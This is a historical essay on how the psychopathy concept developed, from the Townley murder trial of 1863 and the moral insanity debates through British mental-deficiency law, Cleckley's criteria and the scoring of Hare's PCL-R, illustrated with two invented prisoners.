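Elizabeth Goodwin, who was 22, had broken off her engagement to George Victor Townley to marry someone else. On 21 August 1863 Townley, aged 25, went to see her at her grandfather's house in Derbyshire. He spent some hours trying to change her mind, then stabbed her in the neck during a walk. He tried to stop the bleeding, helped carry her back to the house and kissed her. He told everyone there that he had killed her and would do it again.

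At his trial in Derby that December, Townley's only possible defence was insanity. The main defence witness, Forbes Winslow, had a considerable reputation by then and had interviewed Townley twice. He said that Townley's moral sense was "more vitiated than in any man I ever saw", and that Townley claimed to be responsible to neither God nor man. Townley had told him that Miss Goodwin was his property and that he had recovered it by killing her. Townley also believed that six people under a chief were conspiring against him. The defence added evidence about his relatives, including that his grandmother's brother had had ten children, five of them insane.

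Winslow's critics took him to be arguing that a man that wicked must be mad, and Jones too presents the lack of remorse as a central part of Winslow's evidence. Winslow denied that this was his argument. In a letter of 16 December, printed with *The Trial of George Victor Townley for the Murder of Miss Goodwin* (1864), he said that he had relied on Townley's "intellectual delusions", as distinct from his moral perversion. He compared Townley to a man who throws a sovereign into the Thames and explains that he is trying to recover it. No one would call that man sane, Winslow argued, and Townley had killed Miss Goodwin to get her back and could not see that this was absurd.

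That would be a good argument if Townley had really meant to get her back. The Spectator's *Crime and Hypothetical Madness* (1863) instead took his theory to be that he had a right to kill her rather than let another man have her, just as he might shoot his own horse if a highwayman were riding off on it. A man who shoots the horse knows he will not be able to ride it afterwards. On this reading, Townley likewise understood what killing does, but held a monstrous belief about what he was entitled to do.

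The same article attacked the evidence about Townley's family. The writer allowed that inherited insanity could excuse a killing if it weakened the whole mind, caused a particular false belief that led to the crime, or brought on fits of irresistible violence. Each of these should leave traces, but the writer found none. Townley's letters to Miss Goodwin were composed and even dignified. He showed no sign of believing in a conspiracy until months after the murder. A man driven by a violent impulse would hardly have spent hours trying persuasion first. The writer thought jealousy explained the killing well enough, and that the insanity of Townley's cousins explained nothing unless someone could show how the disease had affected him. The writer complained that people who point to a man's ancestors "feel absolved from the duty of interpretation". It is fair to ask anyone who gives a causal explanation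 of a crime to show how the cause led to it, although failing to find a disease by the methods of 1863 did not prove there was none.

The judge, Baron Martin, told the jury to convict if Townley meant to kill, knew that the stabbing was likely to do so, and knew that it was against the law of God, "contrary to the sixth commandment". The jury found him guilty after five minutes.

The rules explain why they did not need more time. Even if Townley had inherited a disease of the mind and it had damaged his reasoning, he still knew the nature of his act, since he told the household that he had killed her. The only remaining question was whether he knew it was wrong. Winslow had conceded under oath that Townley knew he had done "a thing contrary to law", so the defence failed if "wrong" meant illegal.

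If "wrong" means immoral, the defence had slightly more to argue. Townley had shouted at Winslow that he was no murderer, and he may have believed it. But he certainly knew that other people thought it wrong to kill a woman for leaving you, and an unusual opinion about that is not a defect of reason caused by disease. The defence would have had to show that illness prevented him from thinking about the question at all. Winslow came about as close to this as anyone did when he said that Townley seemed "incapable of reasoning upon any moral question".

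His lack of remorse did not help him under either meaning. Remorse is a feeling that comes after the act, but the jury had to decide what he knew at the time. If he had wept and begged forgiveness, the prosecution could have used that to show that he knew he had done wrong, but his lack of remorse did not show that he was unaware of it.

The day after the trial, Baron Martin wrote to the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey. Hansard's *The Convict Townley* (1864) gives the letters. Martin thought the conviction was right, but two medical witnesses had sworn that the prisoner was now insane, and the common law forbade executing a madman whatever his state of mind at the time of the crime. Grey sent the Lunacy Commissioners, who inspected asylums, to examine Townley. They reported that they could not consider him of sound mind, but that he was responsible for his acts under the law as the judges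 had laid it down in 1843. The Spectator reported that they had pressed him about the conspiracy and were not satisfied that it was a delusion. They did not call him sane because of his "extraordinary perverted moral sense" and the history of insanity in his family.

Grey said he would not have stopped the execution on that report alone. But two days before the hanging he also received a certificate of insanity signed by three magistrates and two medical men, and he postponed it. Townley went to Bethlem, where doctors found him sane, and then to prison for life with hard labour. He killed himself there, and the coroner's jury decided that he had been of unsound mind.

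### Symptom or proof of wickedness

The public argument was about remorse, whether or not Winslow meant to rest his case on it. The *Liverpool Daily Mercury* called it a "revolting paradox" to offer a callous killing, and the killer's insistence that he had done right, as evidence of insanity. Another newspaper concluded that, by Winslow's reasoning, a man who believes he is responsible to nobody cannot commit murder, which would give a worse man a stronger defence.

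Townley's lack of remorse was unusual enough to need explaining, which is some reason to treat it as a symptom. Most people who kill someone they love are horrified, and most who face the gallows are afraid, but Townley made no attempt to escape and insisted while awaiting execution that he had done right. However, a healthy man who was thoroughly callous would behave in the same way, so a lack of remorse gives no reason to prefer illness to callousness as the explanation.

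In *The Medical Testimony of Drs. Willard Parker and Gilman*, a critic of the doctors who testified for a forger named Huntington argued that calmness may even be evidence against insanity. The doctors had taken Huntington's indifference in prison as a sign of madness. The critic replied that of the hundreds of insane people he had known in solitary confinement, all except the idiots had been restless, violent or in despair. He thought Huntington was merely exhausted, now that he no longer had to hide his forgeries.

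It is also doubtful that Townley lacked feeling. He tried to save Miss Goodwin as she bled, and even the judge had some sympathy for his "agony of mind". He had no remorse because he thought he was right. The last description of the petrol-station robber fits Townley best, as a man who has judged that his victim's life counts for less than his own claims. Townley stated this judgement, defended it to anyone who asked and stuck to it for months.

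John Hitchman, who ran the Derby county asylum, built his argument on this. Townley's lawyers had asked him to examine their client, and after a two-hour interview he told them he could not support the defence. *An Interview with George Victor Townley, and Reflections thereon* (1864) describes Townley much as Winslow had, as a man with no moral compass and little interest in his own fate. But Townley had no hallucinations, and his absurd dogmas about responsibility were, in a passage Jones quotes, "theories entertained by hundreds of persons" who managed all the duties of social life. An opinion that hundreds of sane people hold is not a sign of insanity. Plenty of Victorian husbands, for example, must have thought of their wives as something like property.

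One reply is that the same opinion might be a conviction in one man and a symptom in another. This is better than replying that those hundreds of people had not stabbed anyone, which is true but leaves the doctor inferring the disease from the crime again. Prichard distinguished conviction from symptom by asking whether the man had changed, and by that test the case for Townley's insanity is weak. The editors of the *Journal of Mental Science*, the asylum doctors' own periodical, rushed out a pamphlet on the case in January 1864. They conceded that his mind might fairly be called morally depraved but denied that he had shown any sign of disease before the murder, and they dismissed Winslow's diagnosis as "a scientific patchwork". They had a profession to protect, and witnesses at earlier trials had mixed their categories just as freely, but the editors seem to have been right about Townley's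 history.

Mayo had already suggested a compromise two years before the murder. He thought that moral symptoms without any intellectual disorder should never excuse a crime, but should be enough to let a family put a relative under restraint before he committed one. The Lunacy Commissioners reached a similar position, and Grey told the Commons that if Townley had been an asylum patient, they would not have certified him sound enough to leave. Mayo's proposal has a practical logic, but it would let a family confine a man as ill and the state hang him as wicked a week later, even though his condition had not changed.

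Newspapers also worried about deterrence. The *Telegraph* thought no one would have been safe if the jury had accepted Winslow's conclusion. This was an exaggeration, since Townley would have spent his life in an asylum, but an acquittal might have encouraged others. Soon after the reprieve, a man named Ralph Wibberley was accused of threatening to cut off his wife's head. She said he had told her there was no law for him now that they had let "that poor fellow" off.

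English defence lawyers stopped pleading moral insanity. When Frederick Baker, a clerk, was tried in 1867 for killing and dismembering an eight-year-old girl, the judge said that the enormity of a crime should never count as evidence of madness, and the *Journal of Mental Science* did not seriously disagree.

### Charles Guiteau, 1881 to 1882

Charles Guiteau shot President James Garfield in Washington in 1881, and Garfield died of the wound. Guiteau said he had acted on divine inspiration. He had claimed inspiration before, in the religious community at Oneida where he once lived and in a Chicago courtroom, where he lectured the judge on the second coming of Christ when he was supposed to be defending a thief.

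The two best-known experts disagreed about whether Guiteau was insane. Edward Spitzka, a New York neurologist, testified that he was. John Gray, who ran the state asylum at Utica, testified last for the prosecution and did not see "the slightest shadow of insanity" in him, according to the obituary *John Purdue Gray* (1887).

James Kiernan, another of the defence experts, explained their side to colleagues two months after the verdict. In the report of that meeting, *Chicago Medical Society* (1882), he diagnosed monomania caused by a congenital malformation of the brain. He admitted that Guiteau had no strongly marked delusion "in a strict sense", but had no doubt that Guiteau shot the president under a delusion. *Abstracts and Gleanings* (1881) reports more specific evidence from another writer: Guiteau had believed that if he got a post at a foreign embassy, a wealthy woman would marry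 him and give him a million dollars, and after the shooting he was carrying a letter that ordered General Sherman to take possession of the jail.

These arguments concern what Guiteau believed, so his defenders were relying on a disordered intellect, not on moral insanity. Gray would have rejected a diagnosis of moral insanity anyway. In 1863 he had told a meeting of asylum superintendents that he had never met a pure case of it in 5,000 cases. In his view, a man with a sound intellect was not ill, however vicious he was, and the only question was whether Guiteau's talk of inspiration came from disease or conceit.

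In *Guiteau's Case* (1882), the judge told the jury that murder requires a killing, malice and "a responsible mind", and that a defendant who pleads insanity has to bring the first evidence of it. The jury convicted Guiteau in January 1882, and he was hanged that June. *Will Guiteau Receive the Benefit of a Doubt?* (1881), a medical editorial written during the trial, was hostile to insanity pleas. But it conceded that Guiteau's foolishness, his sense of a divine mission and the "crazy streak" in his family would have been more than enough for a successful plea in many other cases, had the defendant been richer or the victim less beloved.

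In December 1882 Workman, a retired superintendent of the Toronto asylum, argued for abolishing Prichard's term because a doctor who used it in court could expect to be ridiculed and to see his patient hanged (*Moral Insanity*, 1883). He also doubted that moral insanity ever left the intellect untouched. An Italian survey of 1870 had found that only seven of 46 authorities, none later than Prichard's time, accepted this pure form. Workman had seen no pure case among 2,000 patients of his own, though he acknowledged that this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because asylum doctors usually met patients only once the disease was well advanced.

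Workman was much less confident than the newspapers that courts could tell the sick from the wicked. He retold the case of a lady in Scotland who had posed as a literary figure to one person and as royalty to another, furnished grand houses on credit and cheated jewellers of goods worth hundreds of pounds. Nobody she swindled had doubted her sanity. Then she became plainly insane and died of a brain disease, and her doctor concluded that the disease had caused the frauds. Workman was sure that if it had progressed more slowly, she would have gone to prison with the public's approval. He may have been right about her, but nobody could say when her disease had begun, and she could have been healthy when she committed the frauds.

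## 1864 to 1959: heredity, moral imbecility and the psychopathic personality

After the Townley case, English asylum doctors largely stopped claiming they could detect hidden insanity by questioning a prisoner, and turned to heredity. Jones sees this change most clearly in an address by Thomas Laycock, professor of medicine at Edinburgh, published in 1868. Laycock acknowledged that it was hard to prove a defendant insane if he knew murder was wrong. He then moved on to the tens of thousands of vagrants, drunkards and habitual criminals, most of whom he called "immoral imbeciles". He thought their bodies gave them less self-control than "a well-bred horse or dog", and he wanted to restrict their liberty while they could have children.

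Laycock's evidence was that these prisoners returned to crime as soon as they left prison. An inborn defect would explain this, but so would leaving prison with no job and nowhere to live. To choose between these explanations, he needed to know how many of them stopped offending when somebody gave them work.

### Heredity as evidence

The French psychiatrist Bénédict Augustin Morel set out the most influential theory of inherited decline in a treatise of 1857. He thought that drink, bad food and unhealthy surroundings damaged a person's constitution, and that parents passed the damage on to their children in a worse form, a process he called degeneration. The first generation might be nervous, the second epileptic or alcoholic and the third insane, until the family ended in idiocy and sterility. His evidence was family histories and physical marks such as misshapen ears.

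The family histories counted too many different conditions as evidence of heredity. If a drunken uncle, an epileptic cousin and a suicidal grandmother are all signs of the same inherited taint, then most large families have it, including the families of honest people. Relatives also share houses, incomes and habits, so an ailment that runs in a family need not be hereditary. Biologists later largely rejected the mechanism Morel relied on, in which parents pass on damage acquired during their lives.

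The theory nevertheless changed what doctors meant by moral insanity. According to Lewis (1974), in *Psychopathic personality*, doctors at first emphasised the patient's disturbed feelings, and later how well the condition fitted the idea of degeneration. In an 1891 book review, *Prichard and Symonds in Especial Relation to Mental Science*, the reviewer wrote that asylum doctors almost universally recognised the condition, though lawyers objected to the name, and that one doctor, Yellowlees, considered it always hereditary. He also described the lack of moral feeling as either a departure from the patient's earlier character or "the development of a character natural to the individual". Prichard had relied on a change of character to tell illness from vice, so a doctor diagnosing someone whose character had never changed needed another way to tell the two apart.

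Henry Maudsley, a leading English psychiatrist, thought that some people were born without moral feelings. In 1874 he suggested that such feelings had their own centre in the brain (Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues, 2013, *The neurobiology of moral sense*). He compared people who lacked them to those who are colour-blind or have no ear for music. The comparison is a good one, but we can test for colour-blindness without knowing anything about how a man behaves. We ask him to sort coloured wools, and if he is colour-blind he will make mistakes even if we pay him to get it right. Maudsley had no such test for moral feeling, and nobody had located the centre he proposed.

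In practice Maudsley could end up relying on the crime itself as evidence of insanity. Frederick Baker, the clerk who killed an eight-year-old girl in 1867, had written in his diary, "Killed a little girl; it was fine and hot." Maudsley listed the impulsiveness and ferocity of the killing, the mutilation of the body, and Baker's calm and indifference afterwards, and concluded that "all these indicated an insane organisation". Every item on the list comes from the crime or its aftermath. The *Journal of Mental Science* had better evidence, which was at least independent of the murder. Baker's father had had an attack of acute mania, and a near relative of his father was confined with homicidal mania. Witnesses said that Baker often wept for no apparent reason and that people had kept watch on him for fear of suicide. The journal thought he would have gone insane had he lived. But the weeping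 and the fear of suicide suggest melancholia, and would be odd symptoms of an inborn lack of moral feeling.

The Italian physician Cesare Lombroso looked for evidence that did not depend on the crime. In *L'uomo delinquente*, first published in 1876, he reported measurements of criminals' heads. He concluded that criminals resembled primitive men and that their antisocial tendencies were hereditary and present at birth. His assumption that so-called primitive people were less moral was prejudice. Still, his method had one advantage over Maudsley's, because someone can measure a skull without knowing what its owner did.

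In 1913 the English prison doctor Charles Goring published a comparison of about 3,000 convicts with students, soldiers and other people outside prison, and found no physical type peculiar to criminals. The convicts were on average somewhat shorter and lighter, but poverty could both stunt a man's growth and lead him to steal. Lombroso's claim was wrong, but others could check it, which was not true of most of the family histories.

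### A new word with a changing scope

Meanwhile German psychiatrists were replacing "moral insanity" with terms built on "psychopathic", which originally meant only that something was wrong with the mind. In 1891 Julius Koch published a book on "psychopathic inferiorities", his term for many kinds of odd or disordered behaviour in people who were neither plainly insane nor of low intelligence. Some had been like this from birth and others became so later. Habitual criminals were only a small part of the group, so most of Koch's patients would not count as psychopaths today.

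Emil Kraepelin, whose textbook became a model for later psychiatric classification, revised the category from one edition to the next. In the second edition, Marazziti and colleagues report, he wrote that patients without a moral sense might have an inborn inability to stop or delay their selfish drives. Like Prichard, he did not separate a lack of concern from a lack of self-control. In 1896 Kraepelin introduced the term "psychopathic states" for a constitutional condition, and in 1899 he listed these states among the forms of degeneration, alongside obsessions and sexual perversions. By 1904 he was describing several types of psychopathic personality, including born criminals, swindlers, quarrelsome people who constantly complained, and people driven by urges to wander, spend or drink. The category therefore grouped swindlers, who need patience, with people who lacked it, such as those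 who could not stop drinking.

Kurt Schneider, another German psychiatrist, tried to define the group without condemning it. In a 1923 book he defined psychopathic personalities as abnormal personalities who suffer from their abnormality or make society suffer from it. By "abnormal" he meant far from the average, not diseased. An exceptionally kind woman is also abnormal in this sense, but she is psychopathic only if her kindness makes her or others suffer. Of his ten types, the closest to the modern psychopath is the affectionless, who lack compassion and shame. Other types, such as the depressive and the insecure, mainly made themselves miserable.

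The second half of the definition is difficult because how much a society suffers from someone depends on the society as well as on him. The same stubborn man might be an admired reformer in one country and a public nuisance in another. Schneider could answer that the abnormality has to be there first, whatever anybody thinks of it. But that makes abnormality a matter of statistics, and psychiatrists then use the suffering to choose which abnormal people to study. This is a reasonable way to choose them, but it doesn't explain why they behave as they do.

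In 1930 the American psychologist George Partridge proposed narrowing the term to people whose central problem was persistent antisocial behaviour, and calling them sociopaths. He thought that any person or group could behave sociopathically at times, but that the true sociopath did so chronically and in most areas of life. His narrower definition left out Schneider's unhappy and insecure patients, and it meant that a doctor could identify a sociopath almost entirely by his conduct.

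The new words did not bring agreement. *Psychopathic Personality as a Genetical Problem* (1948), a paper from the website of the psychiatrist Eliot Slater, says that the term was in "inextricable confusion" and that "every authority disagrees with every other". One of those authorities was Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book shaped the modern diagnosis.

### The moral imbecile, 1913

British lawmakers passed the *Mental Deficiency Act 1913* before psychiatrists had reached agreement. The Act created four classes of "defectives": idiots, imbeciles, the feeble-minded and moral imbeciles. It defined moral imbeciles as people who had shown since early childhood "some permanent mental defect coupled with strong vicious or criminal propensities", and whom punishment had done little or nothing to deter.

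Hardly any of Prichard's patients would have qualified as moral imbeciles, because he looked for people who had changed, whereas the new law applied to people who had been this way since childhood. The law also did not mention callousness or remorse. A swindler who felt nothing for his victims would not have been a moral imbecile if the fear of prison deterred him from taking risks. A warm-hearted thief who kept getting caught might have been one, if a doctor found a defect in him.

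The test of punishment became slightly stricter as the bill went through Parliament. The version debated in the Commons on 28 July referred to people on whom punishment "has little or no deterrent effect" (Hansard, 1913), which a doctor might have offered as a prediction. The final wording was "has had", which meant that punishment must already have been tried. But the test could not show that anything was wrong with a person's mind, since many ordinary thieves go back to stealing because they expect to get away with it.

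The definition did not explain what the "permanent mental defect" was, though the word "coupled" implies that it was something separate from the criminal propensities. *Moral Defectives*, an article of 1920, divides people in this category into two classes. Members of the first also had low intelligence, so doctors could certify them as imbeciles or feeble-minded without using the moral category. The category therefore made a difference only for the second class, who had ordinary intelligence and in whom the defect was hardest to demonstrate.

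Being a moral imbecile was not enough to get an adult locked up. The person also had to meet another condition, such as having been found guilty of an offence, being in prison, being a habitual drunkard, or having no visible means of support. Being neglected or cruelly treated also counted, as did receiving poor relief while pregnant with an illegitimate child. Parents could send a son or daughter under 21 to an institution even if none of these conditions applied, provided two doctors and a judicial officer signed the certificate.

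In other cases a relative, friend or local official usually petitioned a judicial officer for an order, with certificates from two doctors. The officer had to see the person and usually needed written consent from a parent or guardian, unless they withheld it unreasonably. He could make the order even if he thought the petitioner had chosen the wrong class of defective. A criminal court could also make an order in place of a sentence. The first order lasted a year. The Board of Control, which supervised the system, could renew it for another year and then for five years at a time, as long as it judged this to be in the person's interests, so a thief who would have served a few months in prison could lose his freedom for decades.

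Historians disagree about the motives for the law. Jarrett (2020), in *Consciousness reduced*, describes one view that it came from eugenics and worries about irresponsible people in a mass democracy, and another that it was mainly eugenic. Jarrett adds the influence of evolutionary psychology. Late Victorian psychologists wanted to show that the human mind had developed gradually from the animal mind, and they used people with severe intellectual disabilities as living examples of a stage between the two. He argues that this idea was central to the concept of the moral imbecile. It would fit Laycock's comparison with horses and dogs, but Laycock also talked about breeding, and it is hard to say which idea mattered more to him.

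In 1927 Parliament replaced "moral imbecile" with "moral defective", and replaced the test of punishment with a test of whether other people needed protection. It defined mental defectiveness as arrested or incomplete development of mind that existed before the age of eighteen, whether inborn or caused by disease or injury. Young, a medical officer at Wormwood Scrubs, wrote in *Moral Deficiency and the Persistent* that one could sometimes prove that a habitual criminal had been mentally subnormal before eighteen. The law depended on such proof, so it was a problem that it was only sometimes available, and evidence of low intelligence in childhood would not have helped with clever criminals.

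### Psychopathic disorder, 1959

The *Mental Health Act 1959* replaced these categories and brought the word "psychopathic" into English law. It defined psychopathic disorder as "a persistent disorder or disability of mind", with or without low intelligence, that "results in abnormally aggressive or seriously irresponsible conduct". The patient also had to require medical treatment or be susceptible to it. Since either condition was enough, a doctor could recommend treatment for someone he did not expect to respond.

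The definition did not require proof that the disorder began in childhood, so a person who changed in middle age could count, as under Prichard's definition. It did not require proof of a lack of feeling either. "Aggressive or irresponsible" covers a man who plans to hurt people, one who can't control his temper, and perhaps one who gambles away the rent.

The rules on detention were narrower than in 1913. Doctors could hold a person of any age for up to 28 days for observation. Without a court order, a hospital could detain him longer for treatment only if he was under 21 and two doctors agreed that he had a psychopathic disorder and needed detention in hospital. The hospital then had to release him at 25, unless his doctor reported that he would probably be dangerous to himself or others.

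Courts could send psychopathic offenders of any age to hospital after convicting them of an imprisonable offence, unless the offence carried a fixed sentence, as murder did. Two doctors had to give evidence, and the court had to think hospital the most suitable way of dealing with the case. A court that sent an offender to hospital could not also imprison him for that offence. A magistrate could send a mentally ill person to hospital without convicting him, but had to convict a psychopathic one first.

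Another subsection provided that no one should count as mentally disordered "by reason only of promiscuity or other immoral conduct". This was a great improvement on a law that had made illegitimate pregnancy a ground for confinement. It also seems to require evidence of a disorder beyond the bad conduct itself, but the definition gave doctors no indication of what would count as such evidence. Parliament tightened the rules again in 1983. *Compulsory Admission to Hospital and Guardianship*, a part of the new law, allowed long-term detention for psychopathic disorder only if treatment was likely to improve the condition or stop it from getting worse. Psychopathic disorder ceased to be a separate category in November 2008 (*Definition of mental disorder*).

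### Wootton's objection

Barbara Wootton, a British economist and sociologist, published *Social Science and Social Pathology* in the same year as the 1959 law. Robert M. Young writes in *Review of Social Science and Social Pathology* that she had sat as a magistrate in adult and juvenile courts and wanted to find out what anybody really knew about crime. She was suspicious of how far psychiatry had expanded. *Time* quotes an article in which she observed that "the tiresome child, the lawbreaker and the unhappy lover" now saw doctors, which implied that they were, or might be, ill.

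Her best-known objection is that psychopathy, as psychiatrists used the idea, explained nothing. Suppose a man has six convictions for assault. He has normal intelligence, no delusions and no detectable brain injury. A doctor concludes from the assaults that he has a psychopathic disorder. When the magistrate asks why he commits assaults, the doctor answers that he has a psychopathic disorder. But all the doctor knows about the disorder is that the man commits assaults, so the answer tells the magistrate nothing new, even though the medical term makes it sound like a cause.

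This matters because people tend to think that a disorder reduces blame. Wootton pointed out that if the misconduct is the evidence for the disorder, a man who behaves terribly all his life has the best evidence that he is ill, and therefore the best excuse. Someone who behaves badly only now and then, and is sometimes sorry, has to take the blame. Newspapers had made nearly the same complaint about Winslow's defence of Townley, but Wootton gave the reason for it.

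The objection does not apply to mental illness in general. The editorial *Criminology, deviant behaviour, and mental disorder* (1974) gives Daniel M'Naghten as the classic example of a man whose illness may have caused his crime. M'Naghten's delusions, which other people had noticed before the shooting, would have been evidence of illness even if he had committed no crime.

A diagnosis based on conduct arguably still has some content, because it supports predictions that could turn out to be wrong. A doctor might infer a lasting disposition from what a man did between 15 and 20, and predict from it what he will do at 30. Similarly, saying that a glass broke because it was fragile tells us that a sturdier glass would have survived the same knock. But this does not give the man an excuse. "He has a vicious character" supports the same predictions, and people normally say it to blame him.

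The standard reply to Wootton is that independent evidence of a defect would break the circle. An investigator would have to detect the defect without using the man's record of misconduct, and preferably without knowing it, as with the wools and colour-blindness. The defect would also have to be more common in people with the diagnosis than in other offenders with equally long records, since otherwise it might just be a mark of being a criminal or of having spent years in prison. And it would have to come before the misconduct, since a brain injury from a fight at 25 cannot explain assaults that began at 15.

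A real defect that preceded the crime might still have nothing to do with it. The investigator would need to explain how the defect led to the conduct, and the case would be much stronger if people with more of the defect behaved worse, or if treating it made them behave better. Lombroso's skulls were independent evidence, but they failed the comparison with other people. Baker's relatives were independent evidence too, but nobody explained how his father's mania could have led Baker to kill a child.

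The most famous case with much of this evidence is that of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through the front of his brain. He had been efficient and serious, but according to the medical reports that Marazziti and colleagues quote, he became insolent, foul-mouthed and impatient of advice, and kept making plans that he soon abandoned. His employers would not take him back. His injury was known independently of his behaviour, and the change in him followed the accident. The case supports only a limited conclusion, because rudeness and abandoned plans are very different from robbery, and one man's injury is little evidence about people who have never had an accident.

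Similar evidence was much harder to find in people without an obvious injury. British psychiatrists had long researched biological markers, and *The Endurance of Uncertainty* (Pickersgill, 2014) covers that work on antisocial disorders from 1950 to 2010.

Independent evidence of a defect would answer Wootton's charge that the explanation is empty, but whether the man is to blame would still depend on what the defect prevented him from doing. A colour-blind driver who runs a red light has a defect that anyone can verify, but he could have seen that the top light was lit.

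## 1941 to today: the modern diagnosis of psychopathy

In the mid-1930s Hervey Cleckley, a psychiatrist at a veterans' hospital in Augusta, Georgia, kept meeting patients who easily passed mental examinations. They talked pleasantly, had no delusions and saw nothing wrong with themselves, but according to their records they could not lead normal lives outside the hospital. According to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the “Psychopath”*, they made up about an eighth of his patients, and no existing diagnosis fitted them. The nearest was "psychopathic personality", which *The Great American Disorder* (Heilskov, 2026) describes as a catch-all for habitual criminals, homosexuals, homeless people and others who had little in common except that society disapproved of them. In *The Mask of Sanity*, Cleckley (1941) tried to pick out a single condition from this catch-all.

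### Max and the sixteen criteria

One of Cleckley's patients was Max, a military veteran and boxer, "bright as a dollar, smart as a whip". While confined, he declared himself an artist of unusual talent. He chewed bread, moulded it into religious figures and graciously presented them to the hospital staff. He then asked to go out to buy paints, later for a private studio, and finally for parole. The staff agreed to every request, and Max promptly got into a bar fight and beat his wife.

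Max was good at getting his way. He worked out what would impress the people in charge, started with a small request and patiently raised it step by step. It is harder to understand what he did with his freedom. If he wanted to stay out of hospital, getting into a bar fight made little sense. Perhaps he only wanted a drink and a fight, in which case he got what he wanted. But Heilskov stresses that Cleckley's patients often acted plainly against their own interests while seeming fully aware of it. An ordinary swindler in Max's place would probably have behaved himself for a few months.

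Cleckley described 15 typical cases at length and drew 16 criteria from them. A teaching text at Hostos Community College divides these into signs of psychological stability, deviant behaviour, and impaired feeling and social ties. The signs of stability include charm, good intelligence and a lack of nervousness. Most healthy people would meet some of these, but Cleckley included them because he thought the appearance of health was part of the condition. The deviant behaviour includes lying, unreliability, poor judgement and a failure to learn from mistakes. The third group includes a lack of remorse or shame, an inability to love and an impersonal sex life.

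None of the criteria requires violence or a conviction. One is antisocial behaviour without an adequate motive, which describes Max's fight well but would not cover a planned, profitable fraud. Many of the patients were not especially dangerous, and some seem to have wished nobody any harm. One patient's mother thought her daughter really meant to stop doing terrible things, but said "she doesn't mean it enough to matter".

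Later researchers often appealed to Cleckley when they disagreed about what belongs in the diagnosis, and they also disagreed about what he meant. Yet no study had systematically rated his 15 patients against his own criteria before *Cleckley's psychopaths*.

### Words without their meaning

Cleckley thought his patients had a deficit that conversation and formal tests could not detect. In a passage that Sackris quotes, he describes a patient for whom beauty, goodness, evil, love and horror have "no actual meaning, no power to move him". The patient also cannot see that these things move other people. Cleckley compares him to a colour-blind man, who can judge distances, tell light from dark and learn from others that grass is green, and so may get by for years before anyone notices. Cleckley's patient likewise picks up the words other people use about right and wrong and can say glibly that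 he understands, but he has no way to find out that he doesn't.

Cleckley called this a semantic disorder, a term he borrowed from the neurologist Henry Head. Head had used it for a kind of aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, in which patients can speak and follow single words but miss the full significance of what someone tells them. Cleckley's patients had no trouble with language in general. He hypothesized that they could use "sorry" or "wrong" correctly in a sentence without grasping what the words meant to everybody else.

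However, "no actual meaning" and "no power to move him" are different claims. A man can understand why a film makes other people cry without being moved by it himself. Cleckley's patients were ignorant if moral words had no meaning for them, like the petrol-station robber on the first description of him, and indifferent if the words had meaning but no power. Cleckley connected the two claims with the theory, reported by Sackris, that a lack of emotion leaves these people unable to understand moral values. This is plausible for love, since someone who has never felt it probably lacks an understanding that a definition can't supply. It is less plausible for injury, since the robber did not need to feel guilty to understand that the attendant would be in pain.

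The hypothesis was also hard to test as Cleckley stated it, because a patient who answers a moral question correctly may only be repeating what he has heard. A fair test needs a question whose right answer he could not have heard from other people, and psychologists did not seriously start looking for one until the 1990s.

Heilskov points out that the hypothesis could also explain why these patients lied so well. A man who doesn't know what guilt is has a clear conscience, so nothing in his manner gives him away. This explanation might fit Max, who may have half believed that he was an artist. It fits Hare's sailboat swindler less well, because he must have known which of his statements were false when he arranged to meet the couple at the bank.

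In the first edition Cleckley suggested that psychopathy was a form of psychosis, though he took this back in later editions. He often compared it with schizophrenia. As Heilskov reconstructs his reasoning, someone who is blind to what love, shame and honour mean fails to perceive a large part of the world that other people live in. This resembles Esquirol's objection to Prichard. It would also cast doubt on whether the patient is responsible for what he does, a question Heilskov raises but leaves open.

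### How the PCL-R works

Robert Hare turned Cleckley's list into a scored test. He published the revised checklist, the PCL-R, in 1991. A trained rater interviews the person at length about his life and also reads his records, because he may be lying. The rater then scores each of the 20 items 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies in part and 2 if it clearly applies. The scores describe how the person has been over most of his life rather than lately. If information is missing, the rater can leave out a few items and adjust the total.

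Eighteen of the items fall into four groups, called facets. Researchers found the groups by factor analysis, a statistical method for finding items whose scores tend to rise and fall together. The interpersonal and affective facets make up Factor 1, which is roughly how the person treats and feels about others. The lifestyle and antisocial facets make up Factor 2, which is roughly how he runs his life and how often he breaks rules. The other two items, about sex and marriage, count toward the total score but belong to no facet.

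Suppose a rater assesses Colin, a 44-year-old prisoner serving his second sentence for fraud. He sold shares in companies that did not exist, always to people he had befriended, including his aunt. He says that she should have read the paperwork. He charms the interviewer, boasts about his brilliance and lies about his education. He is easily bored, and he has lived off and cheated on all four of his wives. But he was a quiet, well-behaved boy, has never hit anyone, and planned his frauds for months. He also has convictions for forgery, theft and driving while banned, and he once lost his parole for failing to report.

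Dean, also invented, is 29 and in prison for robbery. He was setting fires at eight and was in custody at fourteen. He has convictions for nearly every common kind of crime and has gone back to prison after every release. He has never kept a job, and he attacks people who annoy him. He has had many brief affairs but has never lived with anyone. He is sullen, doesn't think highly of himself, and lies rarely and badly. When the interviewer asks about a man whose jaw he broke, he shrugs and says the man shouldn't have been there.

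| Facet | Items | Colin | Dean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Superficial charm; grandiosity; pathological lying; conning | 2, 2, 2, 2 = 8 | 0, 0, 1, 0 = 1 |
| Affective | Lack of remorse; shallow emotion; callousness; failure to accept responsibility | 2, 2, 2, 2 = 8 | 2, 1, 2, 2 = 7 |
| Lifestyle | Need for stimulation; living off others; no realistic long-term goals; impulsivity; irresponsibility | 2, 2, 1, 1, 2 = 8 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 = 10 |
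| Antisocial | Poor control of behaviour; early behaviour problems; juvenile delinquency; revoked release; variety of crimes | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 = 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 = 10 |
| No facet | Promiscuity; many short marriages | 2, 2 = 4 | 2, 0 = 2 |
| Total | | 30 | 30 |

Both men reach the usual cut-off, so a researcher might put them in the same group of psychopaths. Yet they have the same score on only seven of the 20 items. Neither cares much about the people he hurts, but Colin can wait, plan and hold his temper, and Dean apparently can't. We would learn little about Colin from a study that found that psychopaths have poor self-control.

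There are over 14 million ways to fill in the form that add up to 30 or more. Most would be very unusual in practice because people who score high on one item tend to score high on others. But somebody could in theory score 32 with zeros on all four affective items, so a court that hears only the total cannot tell whether he is a psychopath in the sense most people would understand.

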